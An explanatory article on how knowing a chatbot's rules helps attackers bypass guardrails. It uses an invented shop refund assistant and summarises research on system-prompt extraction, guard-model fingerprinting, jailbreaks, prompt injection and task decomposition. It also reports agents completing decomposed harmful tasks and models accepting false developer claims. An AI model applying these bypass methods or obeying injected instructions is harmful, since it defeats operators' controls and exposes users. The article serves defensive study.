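# Chatbot guardrails as an attack surface: how knowing the rules helps attackers bypass them, and how defenders can use the same knowledge

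## What are a chatbot's guardrails, and what counts as a bypass?

A guardrail is any control meant to keep a chatbot within its intended behaviour. The company that develops the underlying language model builds in some guardrails by training it to decline certain requests. The operator, the business that builds a service on that model, adds others, such as written instructions, software that screens messages, and limits on what the chatbot can do in other computer systems. A commercial chatbot usually has several guardrails, so someone who gets past one may still be stopped by another.

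In an invented example, an online shop runs an assistant that answers questions about orders and pays refunds. The assistant may refund up to £100 on an order by itself, and it passes anything larger to staff. The shop does not tell customers about this limit. The one exception is for items that arrive damaged, which the assistant may refund in full without asking anyone. It must never reveal another customer's orders. The model can call three tools, which are functions in the shop's own software. One looks up an order, one pays a refund, and one opens a case for staff.

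### One message, from the chat box to the refund

Suppose a customer writes that a £140 lamp arrived with a cracked base and asks for the money back.

The shop's software sends this message to the model after the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the customer normally cannot see. The system prompt contains the refund limit, the exception for damage and the ban on revealing other people's orders. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many attacks on language models to this arrangement, because instructions and data reach the model as one run of text. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The model usually follows the system prompt, but nothing in this arrangement guarantees that it will.

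Written instructions still make a large difference. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested its models in realistic office applications, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI designed the tasks to be treacherous, so these rates don't reflect everyday use.

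Before the main model answers, the message may be checked by an input guard model, a separate model that labels inputs as allowed or not allowed. Guard models can label outputs in the same way. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a set-up close to the shop's, in which a language model sorts each message using an allowlist of the request types the assistant exists to handle and a blocklist of malicious inputs and known attack patterns. The blocklist can also include off-topic requests. The message about the cracked lamp passes because it concerns a refund, but a request for help with chemistry homework might not. OpenAI checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier scans them for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics, and whatever it flags goes to a specially trained reasoning model, which can block the response.

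The message now reaches the main model, which its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. The shop did not choose these trained refusals and cannot easily change them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company wants its models to rank instructions. A small set of hard rules binds everyone, including operators, but operators and users can override a larger set of defaults. If the shop's instructions conflict with a customer's, the model should normally follow the shop's. None of the hard rules rules out a lamp refund, so the model applies the shop's exception for damage and calls the refund tool with an order number and the amount, £140.

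At this point the assistant's text can trigger a payment, and a guard model that judges text is poorly suited to checking it. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that when Llama Guard, a well-known guard model, judges a command that would erase a computer's files, its verdict depends on the surrounding words rather than on the fact that the erasure is irreversible. A permission check examines the action itself. The simplest kind is a few lines of ordinary code that, for instance, reject any order lookup outside the logged-in customer's account. More elaborate checks use a model. *MAS-Guard* (2026) places checkpoints at the user's message, the tool call, the tool's result and the reply, and one of its checks assesses whether the user's request supports an action that changes something. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) adds a third option, asking a person, to the usual choice between allowing an action and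 refusing it. The shop does much the same when it sends larger refunds to staff. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) explain in *guardscope* that a control can judge only the actions that pass through the point where it sits, a limit that applies to all of these checks. If the assistant could also trigger refunds by emailing the accounts department, a check on the refund tool would not catch them.

An output guard model then screens the reply on its way to the customer, and might catch a stranger's delivery address, for example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the AI company Anthropic that scores the reply as each token (a word or part of a word) is added and can cut it off midway. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns of activity inside the model while it generates text. If a pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses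 the reply, runs a separate check, and resumes if the alarm was false.

Account-level monitoring looks for abuse across many requests or accounts instead of judging each exchange alone. A shop might accept one claim for a cracked lamp, but nine claims for damaged parcels in a month, from three accounts at one address, deserve a closer look. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the same reason for the company's own monitoring, noting that a message can seem harmless while the pattern across conversations does not. Automated systems flag accounts, and trained staff review them in context. The company can ban a user, who may appeal, or take milder measures, such as moving the account to stricter blocking. Much of this happens after the abuse, so the shop may already have paid several false claims.

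Operators stack controls because each of them can fail. *THE ATTACKER MOVES SECOND* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed this for twelve published defences. But stacking helps only to the extent that the layers fail on different inputs. NIST warns that a guard model may have the same blind spots as the model it monitors, and OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its guard models to make shared failures less likely.

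### Intent, written rule and enforced boundary

The operator's intent, in the shop's case, is to compensate people whose goods actually arrived damaged and to have staff look at other large refunds. The written rule is the instruction in the system prompt to pay in full when a customer reports that an item arrived damaged. It is looser than the intent, since anyone can report damage. The enforced boundary is whatever the running system lets through. The shop's programmer set the refund tool to check each payment against a £100 limit unless the model has marked the order as damaged. A customer who is unhappy with an undamaged £160 coat can therefore obtain two payments of £80 and stay inside the enforced boundary, even though the written limit applies to the whole order.

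A bypass is a request that the intent forbids but the system allows. The coat example is one. A false report of a cracked lamp is another, even though the assistant follows its written rule exactly. A false refusal is a legitimate request that a guardrail blocks. For example, a customer might write that the lamp exploded when she switched it on, and an input guard model might block the message because it labels it as talk of explosives.

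Large developers have the same gaps between written rules and model behaviour. OpenAI describes its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, as "an interface, not an implementation", and gives several reasons why its models depart from it. Training may lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong behaviour elsewhere.

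Guard models can add another gap between the written rules and what is enforced. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. They had a language model generate examples of each kind, varied these by paraphrase, translation and known jailbreak styles, and trained the guard models on the result. The guard models therefore enforce a pattern learned from examples, which may differ from the constitution in borderline cases. The surrounding software can also create a gap. In their tests, one participant seemed to have defeated the whole system, but the output guard model had correctly flagged the reply. An error in the surrounding software had allowed up to 128 more tokens to be sent after the flag.

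Tightening that boundary tends to reduce bypasses but increase false refusals. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The increase in refusals can be much smaller. Sharma and colleagues' improved guard models raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would still mean 3,800 extra refusals per million messages, some of them presumably correct.

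Intent is the hardest of these to determine. The shop may never have considered whether to refund a lamp that arrived intact and fell apart an hour later, and until it decides, nobody can say whether a refund would be a bypass. Testers need a clearer standard, so they tend to use a written rule or a fixed list of forbidden requests. A system can do well on such a test and still refund lamps that were never broken.

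### Kinds of attack, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a customer jailbreaks a model trained not to insult people if he gets it to write a page of insults about the courier by presenting the request as a scene for a play. If the same framing also worked for many other forbidden requests, it would be a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project usually requires answers to many questions, and a trick that yields only one answer gives a novice little help.

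Many bypass attempts use a pretext, an unverified claim that makes a forbidden request look allowed. The customer who says he is the shop's regional manager is using one, and so is the customer who falsely says her lamp is cracked.

In a prompt injection, instructions in material the model reads make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a seller might hide a line in a product description telling any AI assistant to recommend that product first, so that a shopper who asks for a fair comparison gets an advertisement. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak by who is working against whom: in a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user. However, NIST and OpenAI also use the term "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the operator's instructions, which is closer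 to a jailbreak under Nasr and colleagues' distinction.

An attacker's view of the system matters as much as the inputs he can send. With black-box access, he can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the system's internals, like anyone typing into the shop's chat window. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the finished text from those who also receive the model's probability scores for each possible next token. White-box access includes the model's internal parameters. Access can also fall between black-box and white-box. For its red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses), OpenAI told outside testers which stage of its safeguards had blocked an attempt.

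A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. The shop might try the same fifty old refund tricks after every software update. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but its results depend heavily on where the list came from. On one of OpenAI's static tests, about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The gap looks so large partly because OpenAI built the list from prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

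An adaptive attack changes to suit the defence, usually over many attempts. A tester at the shop carries one out when she reads each refusal, alters her story and tries again. OpenAI's adaptive tests use automated attackers that do this over several turns of conversation, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt available to the attacker.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a study's stated scoring rule. The rate can depend heavily on which of the two is counted. Suppose a refund trick works on 2% of tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of fifteen succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%, so the shop could truthfully report either figure. OpenAI's prompt-injection results for GPT-6 Astra have a similar spread. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged over single queries.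 On a set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Astra results used different attacks as well as different counting methods, so neither is a corrected version of the other.

### The attack surface

NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. For a chatbot, that means every point where an outsider can influence or observe the system.

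Someone can influence the shop's assistant through the chat box, a photograph of the cracked lamp, or the product descriptions and customer reviews the assistant reads when asked for advice. NIST distinguishes query access (sending messages to the model) from resource control (changing material it will read). A customer has query access, while a seller who writes product descriptions has resource control and never needs to open the chat window.

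The points where an attacker can observe the system are easier to overlook. A customer can see the reply, the wording of a refusal, the pause before it, and whether the money arrives at once or a member of staff writes the next morning. The guardrails are also part of the attack surface. An input guard model reads messages directly from strangers, who can usually tell when it blocks one.

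## What can an outsider find out about the guardrails?

Anyone can read the shop's returns page, which promises a refund for goods that arrive damaged. The page doesn't mention the assistant's £100 limit, or that damage claims don't go to staff. To learn those things, a customer would have to get hold of the shop's instructions to the assistant, work out the rules from what the assistant does, or test the software around it.

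### Published rules and documentation

Some developers publish a good deal. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and xAI has put the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The published prompt includes a marked-off policy section, the principle of "maximal truthfulness" and details of xAI's subscriptions. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used xAI's release to check a prompt they had extracted from Grok.

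Other prompts are public because of how companies distribute their software. The coding assistants Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open source, so anyone can read their prompts in the code. Outsiders recovered prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by taking apart the program that users install. Many guard models are also free to download. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported 335,571 downloads of Llama Guard 3 in March 2025.

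Documentation mostly lists the options but not which one an operator picked. The manual for the shop's refund software might describe a way for a programmer to cap each payment. It wouldn't include the shop's figure, or the fact that the shop meant the cap to cover a whole order but set it up incorrectly.

### Leaked system prompts

The system prompt often contains the operator's choices, which makes it the most informative thing to steal. It is part of the model's input whenever the model answers, so the model can repeat or describe it. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how it decides on refunds, so that she can fill in her claim properly. The assistant replies that it can pay up to £100 by itself, and any amount if the item arrived damaged. By answering an ordinary question, it has revealed the limit and shown that a customer could get around it by claiming damage.

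Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) note in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that strangers have posted the extracted prompts of more than 30 AI products online, including details of the tools each product can call. They also cite the largest count of vulnerable products, by Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions) were open to extraction. All of these custom GPTs run on one company's platform, so the figure is a poor guide to chatbots built elsewhere.

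Zheng and colleagues covered more developers in January 2026, when they used a code agent, an AI program that normally writes and runs software, to extract prompts from 41 commercial models. The agent tried different ways of asking and came to favour those that worked. By their count, it succeeded with all 41 models, 33 of them after a single direct request.

Very little of the text behind that 100% was word for word. Only Grok, 2% of the sample, supplied actual prompt text. Another 29% of the extractions gave specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general commitments to being helpful, honest and harmless, which an attacker could have guessed. In the shop example, the equivalent would be learning that the assistant handles orders politely and protects customers' privacy.

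### Is the recovered text real?

A model asked about its instructions can also make them up. Zheng and colleagues therefore checked whether repeating the same approach gave a stable answer, and whether different approaches gave similar answers. They used a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. Each check produced a score, and an extraction succeeded if the average of the two reached 0.7, where 1 means identical.

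They had some reason to trust this. In experiments with prompts they knew, the agreement score had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. Their version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 for similarity to the published one. Their version of the prompt for one component of Claude Code scored 0.94 against the prompt taken from the installed program.

But a model can be consistently wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named a developer other than their own, and six of those never gave the right one, however the agent asked. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on text produced by other companies' models. Consistent answers about hidden rules could come from the same training. The researchers also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models, and a model reached this way may have no hidden operator instructions to find.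 Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a known prompt to compare against, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Planting a secret avoids the problem. In their own study, published in November 2026, Serpa and colleagues gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code. Nobody could guess such a code, so an exact copy in a reply proves that the model revealed it.

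The agent obtained the secret from 296 of the 363 models in OpenRouter's catalogue. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio, so 86% of the models that answered leaked it. About nine in ten of these leaks took a single message, which usually asked the model to do a routine task with its instructions rather than reveal the secret. The researchers stopped testing a model once it had leaked, so their counts don't show which technique works best.

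The newest models from the large developers mostly didn't reveal the code. The agent failed against Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Grok 4.6 and 4.7, and every GPT-6 model in the catalogue. It succeeded against fairly recent predecessors, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5. Progress hasn't been steady, since GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed their codes even though the earlier GPT-5 had not.

The models that resisted the attacks were tested extensively. In the last stage, when the researcher directed the agent, about 2,700 conversations produced one leak. Serpa and colleagues still conclude only that their own attacks failed, not that all attacks would. Their scoring would also miss a code that a model revealed partially or in disguised form.

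The code had no meaning, so a model might reveal real information more or less readily than the result suggests. It might guard a customer's card number more carefully than a random string, but talk freely about a refund limit that nobody had told it to hide.

### Longer prompts and restricted outputs

Getting 16 characters out of a short prompt is easier than recovering several pages of rules. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, assembled 150 system prompts in five grades of complexity. The simplest described a persona in about 100 tokens. The most complex came from commercial services and could run to 4,000 tokens or more, covering tools, procedures and safety rules. A basic extraction attack on GPT-4o, by then an old model, became less accurate as the prompts became more complex.

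They then restricted what the attacker could see. The model wrote out its reasoning, tool calls and a final answer, but a script passed on only the answer, and accuracy fell again. The shop's assistant already works somewhat like this, since customers see its reply and perhaps a payment but not the call to the refund tool.

It is unclear how much of the first decline came from length, because the longer prompts also had more parts and the two hardest grades included defences against extraction. Li and colleagues' improved attack, which rebuilds a prompt section by section, beat the five older attacks they compared it with, but on average it recovered only 31% of the key terms in the chatbots' prompts. Against six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers, its score ranged from 4% to 77%.

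They counted key terms because the usual measures of similarity can mislead badly. In one example, the true prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. On a common measure of word overlap, a version telling the agent to *refuse* scored 59 out of 100, while a correct version in different words scored 3. A measure designed to compare meaning also scored the wrong version higher, by 97 to 87.

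Counting key terms has its own weakness, because the score penalises omissions but not invented rules. In another of their examples, the target was a warehouse assistant that had to forecast demand whenever stock fell below ten units. The attack recovered that threshold exactly and scored 100% for key terms, but the recovered prompt also gave the assistant duties concerning supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, which the original never mentioned. An attacker without the original would have to try the rules out to learn which ones were real.

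How useful it seems to tell a model to keep its prompt private also depends on the measure. Zheng and colleagues found that a plain instruction to do so reduced the similarity of recovered prompts by 6% on average across four leading models, while a detailed description of known extraction tactics reduced it by 18%. When Li and colleagues added a plain instruction, similarity under their own attack fell by about a tenth, from 81 to 73, but the share of key terms recovered fell from 50% to 15%. An attacker would still have learned roughly what the service was for, but much less about its particular rules. The studies used different models and attacks, so the measure may not explain the whole difference.

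### The pattern of refusals

An outsider can learn from refusals which limits are actually enforced, and these may differ from what the system prompt says. If the assistant immediately pays a £90 claim for an undamaged coat but sends a £120 claim to staff, the customer can infer a limit between the two, and further claims would narrow it down. She still won't know whether the limit is in the written instructions or in the refund tool, and she would have to split a claim to find out whether it applies to each payment or to the whole order.

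Different rules can also produce the same behaviour. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instructed an AI agent either to ask the user before taking consequential actions or to go ahead without asking. On 170 of the 600 tasks in the main test, the agent made the same decision under both instructions, so an observer could not have told from those decisions which one it had. On many of those tasks, the user had withdrawn permission or allowed only reading, and the agent asked for approval under either instruction.

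A bare refusal also hides which guardrail produced it. An explanation reveals more, and small differences between refusals can too. Serpa and colleagues found that one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, never revealed its code but responded in ways that might let an attacker test guesses about the code.

### Identifying a guard model

Yang and colleagues developed AP-Test, a test for identifying which guard model a chatbot uses. It adds text to harmless questions so that one particular guard model wrongly labels them as unsafe while others let them through. If the chatbot refuses those questions, it probably uses that guard model.

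To decide whether the chatbot uses a particular guard model, the tester divides the chatbot's refusal rate by the rate at which the guard model alone rejects the same questions, caps the result at 1 and squares it. A score above 0.5 counts as a match, so the chatbot must refuse more than about 71% as often as the guard model does. If a guard model rejects 98% of the questions and the shop's assistant refuses 49%, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0.25, so the shop probably uses something else.

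The researchers looked for four open guard models: WildGuard and three generations of Llama Guard. They built chatbots on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. For each underlying model, they made one version without a guard model and ten with different ones. AP-Test correctly identified all four guard models every time, whether they checked inputs or outputs. It also made no mistakes on 36 chatbots that combined different input and output guard models, or left one or both out.

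Some of the verdicts were close, despite the perfect score. When the researchers tested for Llama Guard 2 in a chatbot whose outputs Llama Guard 3 was checking, the score reached 0.44. Two guard models that NVIDIA had adapted from the original Llama Guard scored 1.00 and 0.81 in the test for the original. Yang and colleagues counted these as correct because they also wanted to detect adapted versions. An attacker might therefore learn which family a guard model belongs to, but not which model it is.

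An attacker who correctly identifies the guard model can download it and study it in private. The identification doesn't reveal the shop's other controls or any limit in the refund tool. AP-Test first needs a copy of the suspected model to find text that it mislabels, so it doesn't work on the private guard models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. Yang and colleagues tried it only on chatbots they had built, and did not test filters made of fixed rules. Testing for a guard on outputs also requires the chatbot to repeat the test text accurately, which an assistant confined to orders and refunds might not do.

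### Imitating a guardrail

An attacker who can't download a guardrail might try to train a copy. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*. They had a small open model answer jailbreak and prompt-injection attempts, asked the commercial system to score each answer from 0 to 6, and trained the small model to earn higher scores. The copies scored above 0.92 on rule matching. The researchers paid less than $85 for access to the commercial system, though they also had a server with four professional graphics cards.

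However, the commercial system's marks may reveal little about any separate filter around it. The researchers' scoring instructions listed the categories of harm and set the points for a firm refusal, an evasion or a dangerous answer. Up to half the marks depended on how closely the answer resembled the one the commercial system would have given. The copy therefore learned a mixture of the researchers' marking scheme and the system's stated judgement. A guard model screening the conversation might block different content, and its decisions would show up in the marks only if it interfered with the scoring.

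A customer at the shop could likewise describe fifty imaginary claims to the assistant and ask how it would grade various responses to them. She would get a fair picture of what the assistant treats as reasonable, but she wouldn't learn that the refund tool checks each payment separately, because no payment would ever reach the tool.

The rule-matching score is also less direct than its name suggests, because Yao and colleagues calculated it from multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. Two systems could agree on most of these dimensions and still refuse different requests.

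The answers suggest that the copies were much more permissive, at least towards jailbreaks. On those prompts, Llama Guard gave ChatGPT's answers an average harm score of 0.025 and the copy's answers 0.201. The gap was smaller for the prompt-injection attempts, where GPT-4o rated the copy's answers slightly less harmful than ChatGPT's. These averages don't show whether the copy and the original refuse the same requests.

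Yao and colleagues show that someone can cheaply train a model to imitate some of a commercial system's judgements, but they don't establish that the copy reproduces the system's guardrails. Operators may also notice the attempt, and the researchers suggest monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries.

### Recovering a rule and gaining from it

Fu and colleagues showed that an attacker could tell which of two approval rules an AI agent was using without any access to the conversation. The attacker ran a program on the same graphics processor as the agent and timed the program's work. The active rule affected which parts of the model ran, and so how long the attacker's program had to wait. These timings identified the rule with 94.17% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was still 88.82% on tasks where the agent's decision was the same under both rules.

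An ordinary customer could not do this, because the attacker had to share the processor, know both possible rules and the exact task, and measure each combination beforehand. The spying also raised the median time the agent took from 2.5 seconds to 7.5. The method relied on software that runs the selected parts of the model separately, and many services may not use such software.

An attacker who correctly identifies a rule has only learned a setting. In discussing their own work, Fu and colleagues distinguish identifying a rule from getting the agent to take an unauthorised action. Knowing that an agent acts without asking might help an attacker choose a target, but he would still have to plant instructions in something the agent reads and get past any separate check on the action. Fu and colleagues explain that measuring the benefit would require running the same prompt injection on the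 same systems with and without the recovered rule, which they did not do.

Li and colleagues' prompt injections against chatbots succeeded 13.33% of the time without a recovered system prompt and between 40.67% and 76.67% of the time with one, depending on the extraction method. But the injected instruction was worded differently in the two cases, so the increase can't be attributed to knowledge of the prompt alone. The method that produced the 40.67% rate had recovered only 0.34% of the original prompts' key terms, so it provided very little knowledge that could explain the threefold increase.

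## Why does knowing the rules make them easier to get around?

A rule separates requests the assistant should grant from those it should decline. Someone who knows the rule can look for a permitted request that still gets her what the operator meant to withhold. Such a request exists only if the rule, or the system that enforces it, falls short of the operator's intent. This happens in at least five ways, and different knowledge helps an attacker exploit each one.

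### An exception that rests on an unchecked claim

A customer who wants to return the undamaged £160 coat might hesitate to call it torn because she expects someone to ask for a photograph. If she has read the assistant's instructions, she knows that nobody will. She also knows not to mention that the coat doesn't suit her, because that would send the claim to staff.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker that works much this way. The IBM researchers gave it the full policy of a simulated airline's customer-service agent. One part of the attacker picks out the rules relevant to a request, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify. Another part invents a premise under which the rules would allow the request, such as the passenger having bought insurance. A third lists true facts the attacker should avoid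 mentioning. The attack works when the agent accepts the premise without checking it.

Detail can make a claim more convincing without proving it. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chatbots that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. They then asked for a test that would tell a developer from an ordinary user. Claude declined. ChatGPT set questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama set questions, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers didn't prove the user's identity. Similarly, a man who claims to be the shop's regional manager might sound more credible if he can quote the £100 limit. The false developer gained little, however. Qwen and Mistral said, when asked, that his new status brought no extra access, and Llama still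 refused to reveal passwords and similar secrets.

Doubt about a claim can also disappear when one model passes a request to another. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested models that decide whether to approve such requests. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, approved 16% of requests when the record marked the requester's authorisation as unverified, and 87% when the record described it only as reported by the requester. If the shop used a second model to review cases, the note "customer reports damage" might have a similar effect.

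*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that adding unverifiable claims of authority to harmless requests made four small models refuse more often. By contrast, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recorded no refusals in 400 runs across four models when the instructions described an attack on a computer system as an authorised security test. The models and tasks differed, so the two results don't conflict directly. A claim may help when it matches an exception the model already recognises, and otherwise just draw attention to the request. If so, an attacker who knows the exception has an advantage over one who is guessing.

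### A forbidden task in permitted parts

A customer who knows that the refund tool checks each payment separately can split her claim for the coat into two £80 claims, as in the earlier example, so that only the total breaks the shop's rule.

Attackers have split up tasks in practice. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how well this works against AI agents that operate business software. They wrote 253 harmful tasks, such as altering invoices or falsifying logs, and had a language model divide each into an average of six steps. They gave an agent one step at a time and cleared the conversation after each, so the agent could see its earlier work only through the files and records it had changed.

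Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given each task whole, but only 6% to 17% when given it in steps. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh agent, a smaller model that had refused fewer than a quarter of the tasks when given them whole, also complied more often when the tasks came in steps. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in operating the software rather than refusals. Three guard models, shown each step alone, labelled about 97% of them harmless.

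The problem is hard because those labels were reasonable. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work that an attacker would need for 91 forbidden tasks. A filter that sees one request at a time can't tell these requests from an attacker's, because the difference is who will combine the answers. The shop is better placed than most operators because both £80 payments carry the same order number, so the refund tool could add them up. An attacker who spreads the steps over unconnected accounts leaves no such link.

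### Facts the checker cannot see

Suppose the shop also forbids refunds on any order the customer's bank has already refunded. The assistant has this rule in its system prompt, but it can't open the accounts software, where the bank's notices arrive. It may apply the rule as well as it can and still refund a customer who already has the money back. Learning that the assistant can't see those notices would help a dishonest customer much more than reading the rule would.

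Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a benchmark called PhantomPolicy for policy-invisible violations, which they define as actions that the user requested and that look appropriate, but that break a rule because of facts the agent can't see. In one case, a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", contains guidance on pay and is restricted to managers and the personnel department. Nothing in its name or the folder listing shows this.

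The benchmark has 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones, set in an invented company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. The risky cases fall into eight categories, including sending material to someone who has left and mixing confidential figures into a summary for an outside partner. Wu and Gong removed every label that would have given the answer away. They ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on all 120 cases, then reviewed by hand the 600 records of what the models did. The review changed 32 of the labels that the original case designs would have assigned.

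Each model broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases, or 90% to 98%. When the researchers added the company's general rules to the system prompt, but still withheld the facts about particular files and people, the overall rate fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 25%, while GPT-5.4 nano was still at 85%. The rules may simply have made some models more cautious. The errors Wu and Gong report for the safe cases are violations, so it is hard to tell how often that caution led a model to decline a legitimate request needlessly.

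A simple filter that searched the visible content for signs such as sums of money or words about salaries caught 40% of the violations. It rarely raised a false alarm, but most violations contained no such signs. Wu and Gong then tested a checker with access to the hidden facts. It worked out what each proposed action would change and compared the result with the rules. It classified 93% of the records correctly, missing 37 violations and blocking or querying five harmless records.

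That figure depends on complete information. When the researchers randomly deleted half of the entries in the checker's records in a separate test, it caught only about 52% of the violations it had caught with the full set. The system prompt is also relevant to the high violation rates, because it told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

None of the users in the benchmark was trying to cheat, so the results show how often an agent goes wrong by accident when it lacks the relevant facts. They also suggest that someone who knew which facts were missing could cause the same errors on purpose, though the benchmark didn't test this.

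### Two readings of one message

The shop's input guard model and its main model receive the same message but may interpret it differently. Suppose the guard model is meant to block requests for other customers' details. A customer writes that a neighbour took in her parcel, and that she would like to post a thank-you card but has lost the house number. The guard model, trained on more direct requests, labels the message as friendly. The main model infers that the customer wants an address and tries to look it up. The guard model has failed, although the permission check on order lookups should still block the attempt.

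*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested the effect of wording on 647 harmful requests, each with an indirect, a direct and a blunt version that had the same aim. The main model in the test, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. Four guard models flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Of the 344 requests that the main model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, the best guard model missed 153 and the worst missed 321.

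The main model understood the indirect requests well enough to answer them, but it was also less likely to treat them as harmful. Karne attributes both kinds of failure to the models' reliance on blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of the indirect requests unchanged but shifted the internal activity of a guard model, Qwen3Guard, towards the pattern that blunt wording produces. Among the requests the main model had answered, the share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

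Adding a second guard model helped little, because the guard models tended to miss the same requests. Retraining Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness helped much more. It then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the main model would answer, up from 24%.

Length can also cause a mismatch. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Overflow*, point out that some guard models examine only 512 tokens at a time, while the main model reads the whole text. An attacker who knows which guard model a service uses, perhaps from a test like the one Yang and colleagues developed, can look for such differences in private.

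### Helpfulness against refusal

The shop wants its assistant to be helpful, and the model's developer trained it to be, but the assistant must also turn down a pleasant customer whose claim doesn't qualify. A customer who understands this can make a refusal look like bad service, for example by presenting the £160 refund as the last step of a job the assistant has already begun.

The best-known account of the conflict is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is *competing objectives*. A model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If a user asks for the answer in a form that leaves no natural place for a refusal, the model has to break either the form or the rule. The second is *mismatched generalisation*.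 A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it may understand a harmful request in an unusual form, such as a code, that its safety training never covered.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red teaming. GPT-4, then the leading model, answered 3% of them when asked plainly. It answered 22% when the prompt also dictated a cheerful opening for the reply, but only 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. This fits competing objectives, since a refusal is unlikely to follow an agreeable opening. Part of the evidence for mismatched generalisation came from comparing models. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely understood requests in a certain encoding, but GPT-4 could understand them and answered 34% in the most effective version of that attack, so its greater ability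 had created a new weakness.

At least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 for each of the 32 requests, and the same was true of Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude resisted all the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds succeeded. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They could not examine how the companies trained these private models, so their evidence about causes was indirect.

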